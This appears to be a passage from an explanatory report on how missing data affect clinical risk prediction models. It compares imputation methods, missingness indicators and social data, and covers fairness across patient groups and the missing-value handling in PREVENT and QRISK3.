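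The differences were also small in British general practice records, where Hong and colleagues trained models on patients in London and tested them in North East England. For chronic kidney disease, every method that kept the laboratory tests had a concordance between 0.755 and 0.762, while dropping the tests lowered it to 0.630. For cardiovascular disease in people with diabetes, all methods scored between 0.563 and 0.574, with or without the tests, because the inputs predicted the outcome poorly. For death from any cause, MICE did slightly worse when the imputation included the outcome (0.696) than when it did not (0.699). Only laboratory tests had missing values. Ethnicity, smoking and area deprivation were complete, so the study does not show how well the methods handle missing social data.

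### A score with missing parts

Some models use a summary score instead of separate values, so a missing value changes the score. *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers* (Weavil, Rigdon and Lotspeich, 2026) studies the allostatic load index, which measures the physical effects of long-term stress. The index counts how many of ten measurements, such as blood pressure and cholesterol, are unhealthy. People of lower socioeconomic status tend to have higher scores.

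The typical patient in the study had two unhealthy measurements and four missing ones. If such a patient has four healthy measurements, the score could be:

- 2/6, or 0.33, if it ignores the missing measurements
- 2/10, or 0.20, if it counts them as healthy
- 6/10, or 0.60, if it counts them as unhealthy
- a pair of numbers, 2 unhealthy and 4 missing, if the model uses both counts

Weavil and colleagues used each version, along with age and sex, to predict which of 707 patients in North Carolina would be hospitalized. The choice of version made almost no difference in logistic regression. The AUC on patients left out of training was 0.60 or 0.61 for every version.

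Fitting a separate model for each of the 16 patterns of missing measurements looked much better on the patients used to fit the models, with an AUC of 0.72. On patients left out of training, these models had the lowest AUC of any logistic regression method, and their predicted risks had essentially no relationship with who went into hospital. Only 117 patients were hospitalised, an average of about seven per pattern, so this is a clear case of overfitting. The researchers could not properly test the use of a "missing" category for each measurement, because only two patients lacked a body mass index and some training sets included neither of them.

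### When better imputation stops improving predictions

More accurate imputation usually improves predictions only slightly. In *Imputation for prediction*, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024) tested this on 19 datasets after deleting 20% or 50% of the values at random. They scored both imputation and prediction by R², the share of variation explained, where 1 is perfect. Raising the R² of the imputed values by 0.1 typically raised the R² of the predictions by 0.01 or less.

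For XGBoost, the strongest model in the study, the gain was about a quarter of that. With half the values missing, the best imputation method had an R² about 0.3 higher than filling in the mean, which would improve XGBoost's predictions by only about 0.0075. Better imputation helped more reliably when the outcome was a simple weighted sum of the inputs.

Random deletion is the easiest case for imputation. When Le Morvan and Varoquaux made deletion depend on the value being deleted, better imputation helped even less, and without missingness indicators, better imputation made XGBoost's predictions slightly worse on average. A realistic imputed value can hide that the original was missing, whereas a constant keeps that information.

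*Simple Imputation Rules for Prediction with Missing Data* (2021) explains that no method can do better than filling missing values with the mean of the recorded values when the outcome depends linearly on one input and values are missing completely at random. If high values are the ones missing, the best replacement is the average of the missing values, which nobody can calculate from the recorded ones.

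A missing-value indicator can correct the bias from filling in blanks with the average reported value. Suppose risk falls by one percentage point for every $10,000 of income, and patients who report their income average $60,000 while those who don't average $30,000. Filling in $60,000 for the second group underestimates their risk by an average of three percentage points. A model with an indicator can learn from patient outcomes to add three points when income is blank, without having those patients' incomes.

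Le Morvan and Varoquaux found that indicators improved predictions even when values were missing completely at random, so that a blank contained no information about the outcome. Their explanation builds on an earlier finding by Le Morvan and colleagues that the best prediction can jump at a filled-in value. An indicator may make this jump easier to learn. The benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled each patient's indicators, which preserved the number of blanks but not their location.

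Salvador, Sequeira and Cardoso (2026), in *When Does Task-Aware Imputation Matter?*, found a similarly weak link between imputation accuracy and prediction accuracy on 98 datasets with up to 80% of values missing. The correlation between a method's rank for recovering missing numeric values and its rank for classification accuracy was only 0.16 to 0.32.

Newer imputation software does not seem to change this. *One Pipeline, Many Transformers* (2025) introduced TabImpute, a neural network pretrained to fill gaps in any table, and tested how accurately it recovered deleted values in 42 datasets. In Salvador and colleagues' tests, classifiers kept 87.9% of their complete-data accuracy with TabImpute, compared with 89.0% when gaps were filled with the mean. On diabetes data, *Meta-Imputation Balanced (MIB)* (2025) found that two neural networks, one of them generative, recovered values no better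 than simpler methods.

### Indicators and changes in recording

*Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) used hospital records to predict bloodstream infections in patients with a central line (a tube into a large vein). Of the methods compared, missing-value indicators generally gave the best ranking and calibration, and they needed the least time for imputation.

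The same study gives an example of how this advantage could disappear. If a hospital started judging nurses partly on whether they tick a box for each routine check, nurses would tick it for every patient. Whether the box was ticked would then no longer distinguish patients, but the model would still use it.

In Hong and colleagues' simulations, indicators had a lower error than regression filling (0.158 versus 0.167) when recording did not change. After recording changed, the error with indicators rose to 0.171, while the error with regression filling barely changed, at 0.166. This loss was much smaller than in Groenwold's simulation, where the AUC could fall to the level of guessing. Hong and colleagues' models probably lost less because they had many other inputs, including five that were always complete.

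Digitale and colleagues left missing-value indicators out of their comparison because of this fragility. Leaving them out does not remove the risk, because trees with a default branch can also learn from the pattern of missing values, so they recommend monitoring that pattern for changes. American social data need particular care because hospitals have recently lost some incentives to record them. A developer could keep indicators for laboratory tests, where ordering habits may be more stable, and use a model without social inputs when the social fields are blank.

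### Hospitals that record different features

When a hospital never collects a feature, it is missing for every patient there, so its absence cannot help distinguish between them. Yavuz, Erdur and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT*, tested an extreme case with genetic data from people with lung cancer. They trained models on 470 patients with data on 197 mutations, then predicted survival for 102 patients at an American centre that tested for only 22 of those mutations. The other 175 (89%) were missing for every patient there.

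The SHIFT model ignores missing features when it makes a prediction. Its training hides a random share of each patient's features, from none to half. The table gives concordance at the American centre, calculated from the average risk scores of five versions of each model. The Cox model is a standard statistical model of survival.

| Model | Concordance |
|---|---|
| SHIFT | 0.570 |
| SHIFT without random hiding | 0.555 |
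| Cox model, blanks filled with the mean | 0.570 |
| Cox model, blanks filled from similar patients | 0.496 |
| Cox model trained on the 22 shared mutations | 0.497 |

SHIFT only matched a standard model with mean filling. When Yavuz and colleagues scored the five versions separately, SHIFT averaged 0.537, below three models with mean filling (0.545 to 0.558). They also appear to have chosen the maximum share of hidden features after seeing results from the external hospitals, which would bias the comparison in SHIFT's favor.

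The two Cox results suggest that chance played a large part. Filling 175 mutations with their means adds the same amount to every patient's score, so only the other 22 affect the ranking. A model trained on those 22 alone should rank patients about as well, but its concordance was 0.07 lower. With 102 patients and predictions this close to guessing, such differences are weak evidence that any method is better.

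Random hiding also improved SHIFT's results on two outside groups of brain cancer patients who had no missing features, perhaps because it stopped the model from relying too heavily on a few inputs. Adding the 102 incomplete patients to the training data raised concordance in another lung cancer group from 0.602 to 0.629. A hospital that lacks most features may therefore still be worth including in training, although this lung cancer group had only 101 patients.

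*Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to serve groups of patients with different features. A developer can use only the features that all groups share, build a separate model for each group, or build one model that converts each group's features into a common format. The researchers tested them on 920 patients from four heart hospitals and on 17,005 participants in an American health survey, grouped by how much of the assessment each participant had completed. The table shows accuracy in the group with the worst results.

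| Approach | Heart hospitals | National survey |
|---|---|---|
| Shared features only (better of two versions) | 65.9% | 66.5% |
| Separate models | 74.8% | 60.8% |
| One model with a common format | 74.4% | 65.7% |

Using only shared features lowered performance at the worst-served heart hospital by about nine percentage points, but it was the best method in the survey. Konti and colleagues suggest that the features shared by all survey groups already contained most of the useful information. If social data add as little to a model as they did in the Dutch study, a hospital that never collects them may lose little by using a model without them. This would not apply to outcomes such as homelessness, for which social data add more.

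### Variables missing for 70% to 90% of patients

The Cosmos audit showed that American social data fall in this range. None of the comparisons above tested social data with this much missing, but the housing example can show what imputation could recover.

Suppose a hospital has housing answers from a large random sample of its patients. It can accurately estimate that 43% of patients with an earlier admission have unstable housing, compared with 11% of the others. If it uses these rates to randomly fill in missing answers for 1,000 patients, it will label about 200 as unstably housed, which is the correct total, but only about 60 of those labels will be right. Choosing the most likely answer for each patient would be worse, because neither rate exceeds 50% and the hospital would label everyone as stably housed.

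Better software could not impute housing accurately, because an earlier admission explains only 13% of the variation in housing and the record contains no other predictor of it. The imputed answers also add nothing to a readmission model that already includes earlier admissions. Any benefit from the housing question comes from the answers patients gave and from whatever can be inferred from a missing answer.

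The next table shows the effect of how complete the housing data are, assuming that blanks are random and that patients with blanks get predictions from a model that omits housing. The last column is a rough estimate of how many training records developers need before housing answers improve predictions for the patients who gave them.

| Patients with an answer | Average reduction in squared error, all patients | Training records needed |
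|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0035 | 100 |
| 30% | 0.0010 | 540 |
| 20% | 0.0007 | 850 |
| 10% | 0.0003 | 1,800 |

A variable missing for 90% of patients can still be worth keeping in a large health system, which has many records from those who answered, but a small study may do better to drop it. Weavil and colleagues had C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, for only 6 of 707 patients and creatinine clearance, a kidney test, for only 1. Six patients are too few for any imputation method to fill in the rest reliably, particularly when doctors probably tested those six because they were worried about them.

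Filling in many missing values (imputation) pulls predictions towards the average. Hong and colleagues found that when much of the record was missing, imputation could lead models to underestimate risk in severely ill patients and overestimate it in very healthy ones.

Another danger is that more data may be missing in use than in training. Salvador and colleagues tested this on 36 datasets with a method that trains the imputation and the classifier together, so that the imputed values help classification even if they are not the true values. With 30% of values missing in training and 70% in use, it beat the best standard imputation method in 82% of tests, by an average of 11 percentage points in accuracy. When only 10% were missing in use, it was slightly worse on average. The comparison did not include indicators or trees with a default branch, and only five of the datasets were medical,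 so it is unclear whether a hospital would see the same gain.

Asking more patients has a more predictable benefit. In the housing example, raising the share of patients with an answer from 20% to 40% would double the average reduction in error, from 0.0007 to 0.0014. No method of filling in the same random blanks could achieve this.

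## Studies of who bears the errors when data are missing

Poorer patients tend to have less complete records, and some models miss more of the sick people among them. In an early study of children with persistent asthma in Minnesota, researchers ranked families by an index based on the value and size of their homes in property tax records, and tested a model that predicted asthma attacks over the next year. They reported the balanced error rate, which is the average of the false negative rate and the false positive rate (the share of patients without the outcome whom the model flags). It was 53% in the poorest quarter and 39% in the rest, a ratio of 1.35. The poorer children's records also had more gaps, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*. Asthma severity was missing for 41% of them, compared with 24% of the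 others.

However, the test group had only 15 children from the poorest quarter, and eight of them had an attack. The model identified three of the eight. If it had identified five, the two error rates would have been almost equal.

*Assessing the Impact of Sociodemographic Factors on Artificial Intelligence Models*, a more recent study of dementia, applied the same index to two groups of patients. People of lower status had higher balanced error rates in both groups, except with one type of model in one group. The researchers suggest a different cause, the much larger number of people of higher status in the training data.

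Emptier records don't always mean worse predictions. In *Conceptualizing bias in EHR data*, models of childhood obesity performed slightly better for African American children and children on Medicaid than for all children combined. The effect of missing values depends on why they are missing and what the software puts in their place.

### Fewer visits leave fewer values

People who put off care because of its cost give doctors fewer chances to record a diagnosis. Zink, Luan and Chen (2024), in *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance*, studied missing diagnoses among 134,513 participants in All of Us, an American research programme that links health records to surveys. They counted a diagnosis as missing if a participant reported it but the record did not contain it. For 29 of 37 conditions, diagnoses were missing more often for people who had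 delayed care or struggled to afford it. Among participants who reported hypertension, for example, the diagnosis was missing for 47% of this group and 41% of people with standard access.

The researchers then used the records to predict who would develop type 2 diabetes within two years. The AUC did not differ significantly between the groups, but sensitivity did. The model caught 66.4% of new cases among people with standard access, 58.2% among those with cost problems and 57.0% among those who had delayed care.

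Adding participants' self-reported conditions raised the figure from 58.2% to 69.4% and closed most of the gap. Adding whether each participant had standard access made little difference. This suggests that the model lacked information about the health of patients with poor access, and that data on their access could not replace it.

The size of the gap is less certain than Zink and colleagues' margins of error suggest. They report margins below one percentage point, but only about 310 of the 52,046 people in this test developed diabetes, and even a group with half of those cases would have a margin of about eight points. Outcome data can also be missing, just as the inputs can. Someone who develops diabetes but never sees a doctor is counted as healthy, so the model may miss more cases among people with poor access to care than these figures suggest.

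Filling in missing data does not necessarily help the disadvantaged group most. In *Exploring the impact of missingness on racial disparities in predictive performance*, Teeple, Smith and colleagues studied a model that helps emergency departments decide who needs care first. One input is the problem list, where clinicians enter a patient's conditions. They ran the model twice on visits to a Baltimore hospital, first with the list as it stood on arrival and then with the fuller list from the end of the visit.

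With the fuller list, the share of hospital admissions that the model missed fell from 41.7% to 27.3% for Black patients and from 38.5% to 22.6% for White patients. The AUC for admission rose by almost the same amount in both groups (0.057 and 0.058). But staff had filled more gaps for White patients. The share of visits with an empty list fell from about 36% in each group to 20% for White patients and 24% for Black patients.

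The experiment could restore only information that someone eventually recorded, so it may understate how much missing data harmed Black patients, who were also more likely to leave before seeing anyone. It may also overstate the benefit of restoring data for both groups, because staff have more time to update the lists of patients they admit, and a fuller list would then partly reveal the outcome. Teeple and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the analysis without updating two conditions that often begin in hospital, but this does not rule out the problem for the other conditions.

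### Averages that come mostly from the majority

When software fills blanks with an average, the largest group mostly determines that average. Suppose 900 patients have a mean systolic (upper) blood pressure of 130 and 100 patients from a minority have a mean of 145. The overall mean is 131.5. If the software enters this value for every blank, it is 1.5 too high for the typical majority patient and 13.5 too low for the typical minority patient. If each ten points of pressure adds two percentage points of risk, the model underestimates the minority's risk by 2.7 points and overestimates the majority's by only 0.3. These errors are hardly visible in the average across all patients. If blanks are also more common in the minority, the mean of the recorded values moves even closer to the majority's.

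Filling in a "normal" result for a missing test can cause a similar error. *Potential source of bias in AI models* describes the common assumption that a test nobody ordered would have been normal, using lactate tests for patients with sepsis as its example. This assumption is reasonable for patients whom doctors watch closely, but less so for those whose illness doctors tend to overlook.

An obvious remedy is to include each patient's group in the imputation model. Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022) tested this on 36,296 intensive-care patients in *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence*. They filled in missing laboratory results using MICE, with and without group membership, and then predicted which patients would die within a week. The AUC was 0.738 with group membership and 0.742 without it, so a developer who checked only overall performance would see no reason to prefer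 either method.

The choice of method mattered a lot for Black patients. If the hospital gave priority care to the 30% of patients with the highest predicted risk, using group membership would halve the priority that Black patients received and double the gap in missed deaths. But the same method had the smallest gap between women and men. The test set had only about 3,600 patients, and few of them can have been Black patients who died, so the exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain.

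Jeanselme and colleagues simulated 10,100 patients, about 100 of them in a minority group, and controlled why values were missing. Adding group membership raised the AUC for the minority by about 0.1 when the minority had poor access to care, but it made the minority's predictions worse when doctors followed testing guidelines written for the majority's symptoms. With so few minority patients, an extra input can add more noise than information.

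Dropping incomplete records is no safer. *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (2025) describes an earlier comparison on six standard datasets in which imputation was more accurate than dropping incomplete records but less fair. Jeanselme and colleagues cite other researchers who found that filling in missing values with the mean was fairer. A developer therefore has to test the options on local data, separately for each group.

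### When an indicator learns who gets tested

Doctors order fewer tests for patients who seem well, so a model that includes a missingness indicator can associate a missing test result with lower risk. This association is wrong for people who go untested for other reasons.

Suppose a disease affects 20% of patients in both a majority group of 900 and a minority group of 100. In the majority group, doctors test 80% of patients who have the disease and 20% of those who don't. In the minority group, whose members see doctors less, they test 40% of patients who have the disease and 10% of those who don't.

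| | Patients tested | Who have the disease | Patients not tested | Who have the disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 288 | 144 (50%) | 612 | 36 (5.9%) |
| Minority | 16 | 8 (50%) | 84 | 12 (14.3%) |
| Everyone | 304 | 152 (50%) | 696 | 48 (6.9%) |

A model whose only input is whether a patient was tested gives every untested patient a risk of 6.9%. The model is perfectly calibrated overall, but 6.9% is slightly too high for the majority and less than half the true risk for the minority. If the hospital follows up everyone with a predicted risk above 20%, it misses 20% of the sick patients in the majority and 60% in the minority.

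Jeanselme and colleagues found that missingness indicators gave the highest overall AUC, 0.786, on intensive-care data. In their simulations, the indicators helped when doctors mainly recorded results they expected to be abnormal, but hurt when the minority group had poor access to care.

Indicators also did badly in a study of palliative care, which relieves the symptoms of serious illness. In *Evaluating equity in performance of an electronic health record-based 6-month mortality risk*, Teeple, Chivers and colleagues tested a model on 41,327 patients at three urban hospitals. The model predicts death within six months and prompts a consultation for patients at high risk. The share of deaths it missed was 4.9 percentage points higher among Black patients than among White patients. The pattern was similar for Hispanic patients, patients with Medicaid or no recorded insurance, and those from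 poorer postal areas, although the AUC did not consistently differ between groups.

*Missingness and Equity of Clinical Model Predictive Performance* (Teeple, 2023) compared missingness indicators, multiple imputation and separate models for each pattern of missing laboratory values. None of them removed the disparity between Black and White patients. Missingness indicators produced the largest disparity and would have directed more palliative care to White patients.

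Missing laboratory values may not be the main cause of this disparity. The Black patients were younger on average, and age had the second-largest effect in the model. The model would therefore tend to give them lower predicted risks even if every test result were present, and no method of filling in missing values can correct that.

### For and against adding social data

A model that lacks a social fact tends to underestimate risk for the people that fact affects, as with the unstably housed patients in the earlier example, so adding the fact should make the model fairer. Researchers at Northwestern University found this in a study of 210,368 patients with heart failure. They predicted which patients would die in hospital or have a long stay, and their best model missed more of the high-risk patients among women, Black patients and poorer patients. Adding 15 social measures made the model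 fairer without making it less accurate. In a press release quoted in HealthITAnalytics' *Using Social Determinants of Health Data in Machine Learning Reduced Bias*, Yuan Luo, the senior researcher, said that models given these variables can learn to correct for such biases.

The measures described patients' neighbourhoods, so they could not correct for differences between neighbours. Still, the result agrees with that of Yang and colleagues, who found that predictions were fairer in some subgroups after they added county data.

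Hu, Cordella and colleagues (2025) are less optimistic in *Accounting for racial bias and social determinants of health*. They studied 164,041 patients at Boston Medical Center who had a diagnosis of hypertension or raised blood pressure readings, and predicted which of them had at least one systolic reading above 160. The models used information such as age, race, language, smoking, depression, neighbourhood income and eight social needs from a questionnaire, but no clinical measurements. The best model reached an AUC of 0.745, which is high for these inputs.

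Hu and colleagues trained separate models for Black and White patients and flagged everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. Black patients had a higher false positive rate than White patients (27.7% versus 5.9%) and a lower false negative rate (43.1% versus 73.8%). The researchers conclude that racial and social variables predict blood pressure well but lead to biased models.

The study can't show that the social data caused the bias, because the researchers didn't compare the model with one that lacks those data. They also recorded every missing answer as "no", including answers about social needs and smoking. Only about 12% of the patients counted as having ever smoked, which is so low that many of those with missing answers had probably smoked.

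A recorded "yes" may therefore partly mean that the patient came in often enough for somebody to ask. Patients who visit often also have more blood pressure readings, and so more chances of one above 160. This could help explain why recorded smokers had five times the odds of a very high reading. It could also inflate the apparent effect of food and transport needs.

Social data can do harm when a model predicts the wrong thing. *KAISEN* (2026), which describes a tool for checking models group by group, cites a widely used American algorithm that treated healthcare costs as a measure of need and gave Black patients lower scores than equally ill White patients. If people who can't afford care also spend less on it, adding their income would help such a model predict their spending more accurately, but it would also lower their scores further and exclude more of the people who most need help.

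### Whether a high score brings help or a refusal

Even a perfectly calibrated model has different error rates in two groups if the outcome is more common in one of them. Suppose a model gives every patient a risk of either 60% or 20%, both correct, and flags those at 60%. It flags 50 of 100 patients in group A and 20 of 100 in group B.

| | Patients with the outcome | Missed | Patients without the outcome | False alarms |
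|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 | 10 (25%) | 60 | 20 (33%) |
| Group B | 28 | 16 (57%) | 72 | 8 (11%) |

This resembles the Boston result. Part of that gap may have the same cause, since 46% of the Black patients had a very high reading, compared with 29% of the White patients. *KAISEN* notes that a model generally can't have equal error rates, equal shares of patients flagged and good calibration within each group at once. Somebody has to decide which matters most, and the answer depends on what happens to the patients the model flags.

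| Prediction | Group and comparison | Cases missed | False alarms | What a high score may bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | Poorest quarter, others | 62%, 41% | 43%, 37% | Closer treatment |
| New diabetes | Cost problems, standard access | 42%, 34% | Slightly fewer | Prevention |
| Death within six months | Black, White | 5 points more | 6 points fewer | Palliative care |
| Very high blood pressure | Black, White | 43%, 74% | 28%, 6% | A call or clinic visit |
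| Readmission | Black, White | Fewer | More | Follow-up after discharge |
| Long-term opioid use | Black, White | Fewer | More | Less pain relief |

The readmission row comes from *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, which tested LACE and other models in Maryland and Florida. Low-income patients also had more false alarms and fewer missed readmissions than others. If a flag brings a nurse's visit, these errors benefit Black and low-income patients. If an insurer used the same score to avoid expensive patients, the errors would harm both groups.

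The last row shows the same pattern of errors, but these errors could harm patients. In *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups*, Ladhania, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied a model that predicts who will still be using opioids long after surgery. A doctor who sees a high score may prescribe fewer opioids, so a false alarm could leave a patient in pain. Black patients in the United States already have worse access to these drugs.

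Hu and colleagues assume that flagged patients receive help. They argue that a false alarm only gives extra support to someone who may not need it, while a missed patient may go on to have a stroke or heart failure. They therefore lowered the thresholds to 29.6% for Black patients and 24.5% for White patients, so that each model missed 25% of cases.

Among 1,000 White patients, this would reduce the number missed from 216 to 73 but raise false alarms from 42 to 334. That trade is worthwhile if the response is a text message. If a clinic's staff can call only 100 people, the longer list is of little use, because they still have to choose whom to call, and equal error rates do not determine who gets help.

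### Social data for checking a model that doesn't use them

Leaving race or income out of a model doesn't prevent it from treating groups differently, because other inputs can carry much of the same information. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review, describes software that inferred patients' self-reported race from medical images. A hospital therefore needs social data to check a model, even one that doesn't use those data. Zink and colleagues could find the diabetes gap only because they had survey data on whether people could afford care.

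The hospital can leave these answers out of the model and use them only to compare errors between groups. This also prevents the model from depending on a field that later goes missing. But the audit needs reasonably complete answers. Suppose 100 patients with unstable housing return to hospital and half of them have answered the housing question. If the model misses 20 of the 50 who answered and 40 of the 50 who didn't, the true false negative rate is 60%, but an audit of only those who answered would find 40%.

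Data that are recorded late can also cause errors. Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?*, examined records of more than 5 million patients at over 1,000 American primary care practices. Many patients' race was missing at first and was recorded only after later visits, and the delays differed between racial groups. An audit run before the data were complete could therefore be badly wrong. At individual practices, it was not unusual for estimates of how common a condition was within a group to be off by ten percentage points or more.

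Guessing the missing answers did not solve this. Gosciak and colleagues tried a standard method that infers race from names and addresses. It was fairly accurate for individuals but did not significantly reduce the errors across all the health outcomes they studied. This may be because the people it misclassifies are unusual for their group, such as Black patients in mostly White areas, and their health may be unusual too. In *Handling Missing Race and Ethnicity in an EHR-Based Study*, which used the records of children in Atlanta, the best methods identified ethnicity correctly for about 91% of children but did worst for Hispanic children, whom an audit would particularly need to identify.

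An address can still help if the hospital links it to the right data. In the Minnesota asthma study, only six children in the test group fell in the most deprived category of a neighbourhood index. None of them had an attack, so the researchers could not calculate a false negative rate for that category. The index based on each family's own home put 15 children in its poorest quarter, and eight of them had an attack. These numbers are still too small for a reliable audit, but they allowed some comparison.

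Software can also search for groups of similar patients for whom the model does badly. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, tested such methods and consider them practical for monitoring. These methods can detect a problem that nobody thought to look for. However, they might find a group with short records and many missed diagnoses without revealing that most of its members are uninsured. The hospital would then know that the model fails these patients, but not whether to change the model or help them pay for care.

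Auditors also need to choose the right measure, because a high AUC doesn't prove that a model is fair. In Ladhania and colleagues' study, the AUC was 0.93 for Black patients and 0.86 for White patients, yet the same model raised more false alarms for Black patients. The Black patients were a more varied group, and patients whose risks differ widely are easier to rank. When the researchers compared them with White patients who had similar characteristics, the AUC gap shrank from 0.066 to about 0.04. Ladhania and colleagues suggest that earlier inequalities in care can make a model look better than it is. They can't establish this by matching patients, because any difference in the mix of patients could have the same effect.

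A simple way to check whether missing answers affect an audit is to run it with and without the people whose group is unknown. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) did this for software that helps decide whether an insurer will approve treatment in advance, where a mistake can delay or block care. Leaving out people with unknown sex, age or socioeconomic status did not change the conclusions about those characteristics. This is reassuring only if the people with unknown values resemble the rest.

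A more reliable approach is to ask a random sample of patients about their circumstances and follow up those who don't answer. The sample has to be large, because only patients who have the outcome count towards the false negative rate. A hospital needs about 380 patients with the outcome in a group to measure that group's rate to within five percentage points. If a fifth of all patients have unstable housing and 32% of those return, as in the housing example, the hospital would have to survey roughly 6,000 patients. A margin of ten points would require only about 1,500.

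## Missing social data in models already used in care

Two widely used heart risk calculators, the American PREVENT and the British QRISK3, take account of how deprived a patient's neighbourhood is. PREVENT includes a term for a missing value, which applies when the neighbourhood is unknown. QRISK3's published code has no such term, so the patient's score depends on what other software fills in.

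### A missing ZIP code in PREVENT

The American Heart Association released the PREVENT equations in 2023. They estimate the 10-year and 30-year risk of cardiovascular disease for adults aged 30 to 79 who don't yet have it. The basic version uses age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol, kidney function, diabetes, smoking and medication. Doctors can add two laboratory tests and the Social Deprivation Index, which ranks ZIP code areas from 1 (least deprived) to 10 (most deprived).

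MDCalc, a website of medical calculators, publishes the coefficients, so anyone can work out what a blank does to a patient's score. Take a man of 60 who doesn't smoke, has no diabetes and takes no relevant drugs. His systolic blood pressure is 135, his kidney function is normal (an eGFR of 90), and his total and HDL cholesterol are 5.2 and 1.3 mmol/L. In the version with the deprivation index, his 10-year risk is:

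risk = e^x / (1 + e^x), where x = −2.686 + the term for his neighbourhood

| Deprivation index | Term | 10-year risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0 | 6.4% |
| 4 to 6 | 0.089 | 6.9% |
| 7 to 10 | 0.292 | 8.4% |
| Missing | 0.151 | 7.3% |
| Basic version, without the index | – | 7.2% |

If he lives in a deprived area, entering his ZIP code would raise his estimated risk enough for him to be prescribed medication. According to MDCalc's *Predicting Risk of Cardiovascular Disease EVENTs (PREVENT™)*, American guidelines recommend medication for someone with his blood pressure if the risk is at least 7.5%. Below that, he should first try three to six months of changes to diet and exercise.

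The term for a missing index works much like an average of the terms for the ten ranks. If patients were spread evenly over the ranks, the average term would be 0.143 for men, close to the 0.151 used when the index is missing. For women, the average would be 0.140, but the term for a missing index is 0.189. Women in the training data with no index may have had a somewhat higher risk than other women, though an uneven spread of patients over the ranks could also explain the difference.

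Across all patients, the deprivation index adds little to PREVENT's predictive performance. Its developers found that adding all three optional inputs raised the equivalent of AUC by only 0.004 in women and 0.005 in men. But a model that omits deprivation can still underestimate risk for the poorest patients. In a study of 15,506 people, SCORE2, which has no deprivation input, predicted that 4.63% of the most deprived group would develop cardiovascular disease, but 6.43% did.

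When the social deprivation index is left blank in PREVENT, the patient's ZIP code should usually still be known. The American Heart Association's *PREVENT FAQs* explain that the three extra inputs are optional because they aren't clinically indicated for everyone and may not be routinely available. That is a good reason to make the laboratory tests optional, but a weaker one for the index, since Khan and Shah, in an editorial on the equations, describe patients' ZIP codes as almost universally available. A blank more likely means that the doctor chose the basic version or didn't fill in an optional box. Software that took the ZIP code from the patient's record would prevent most of these blanks.

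Programs also handle missing inputs differently. MDCalc tells users to choose the basic version if they have no optional inputs, a single-input version if they have one, and the full version if they have all three. These instructions don't cover patients with two. *Calculate AHA PREVENT Risk (full model)*, a function for the statistical language R, applies the term for a missing index when the user enters neither an index nor a ZIP code. If the user enters a valid ZIP code that has no index, however, the function doesn't treat the index as missing and appears to return no risk estimate. For the same patient, another R package leaves out the index and uses the basic version, unless laboratory results are available.

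Filling in missing clinical values can reintroduce a variable that a model's developers deliberately left out. PREVENT doesn't use race, but researchers who evaluated it on Duke University's health records filled in missing laboratory results and vital signs with the median for the patient's race and sex, as reported by AJMC (2026). Two patients who were missing the same values and differed only in race could therefore get different risk estimates.

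### A missing postcode in QRISK3

In England, adults aged 40 to 74 who attend an NHS Health Check should have their risk calculated with QRISK, according to NHS Health Check's *QRISK®3 Explained*. QRISK3 includes the Townsend score, a measure of neighbourhood deprivation that the software looks up from the postcode. Higher scores mean more deprivation. In the data used to build QRISK3, the average score was about 0.4 and the standard deviation was a little over 3.

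The code published by ClinRisk (2017), the company behind the calculator, requires a number for the Townsend score and has no rule for a missing value. The public QRISK website tells users to leave the postcode blank if they don't know it, so some other part of the software must supply a value. *QRISK3®*, a help page from the vendor Full Health Medical, mentions only "estimated data" for optional items left blank.

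If a missing Townsend score is replaced with zero, which is close to the average, a doctor may classify a patient from a poor area differently. One example is a white woman of 60 who doesn't smoke and has none of the listed conditions, but whose brother had heart disease before he was 60. Her body mass index is 27, her systolic pressure is 135, her ratio of total to HDL cholesterol is 4.0, and her blood pressure varies by an average amount. Her 10-year risk is 11.4% with a Townsend score of 7, about two standard deviations above average, and 8.1% with a score of zero. English guidance has used 10% as the threshold for high risk, so the missing postcode would move her below it.

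The effect depends heavily on age because the deprivation term interacts with age. Entering 0 instead of 7 removes a 73% increase in the rate of disease for a woman of 40 and a 43% increase for a woman of 60, but changes almost nothing for a woman of 80. A rule that treats every missing postcode as equally serious would therefore be too strict for older women and too lax for younger ones.

QRISK3's developers excluded patients without a Townsend score, for whom an average is least suitable, from the data used to build the model. They explain that these patients had usually moved into new houses whose postcodes weren't yet linked to deprivation data, or were homeless or had no permanent address. These two groups probably have very different risks.

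QRISK3 also has a default for ethnicity, which can matter more than the postcode. The developers put patients with no recorded ethnicity in the same category as white patients, although ethnicity was missing for 35% of women and 40% of men. If the woman in the example were Pakistani and had a Townsend score of zero, her estimated risk would be 13.8% with her ethnicity recorded and 8.1% without it.

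### Missingness indicators in hourly predictions

Heart risk calculators usually run once, during an appointment, while hospital models may run every hour on a record that is still filling up. This difference can change whether missingness indicators help.

Singh, Sato and Ohkuma, in *On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care* (2021), trained neural networks on intensive-care records from one American hospital system and tested them on 20,000 patients from another. One version had a missingness indicator for each of 34 measurements, and the other had none. When the networks used data from each patient's whole stay to detect whether the patient had developed sepsis, the indicators raised the AUC from 0.889 to 0.907. When the networks made a new prediction every hour from the data available by then, the indicators lowered it from 0.766 to 0.757.

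Both tests used the same second hospital, so differences in testing habits between hospitals can't fully explain the reversal. Timing probably matters more, because by the end of a stay the record contains tests that doctors ordered when they already suspected sepsis, so the indicators partly reveal the doctors' diagnosis. An hourly model has to predict before most of those tests have been ordered.

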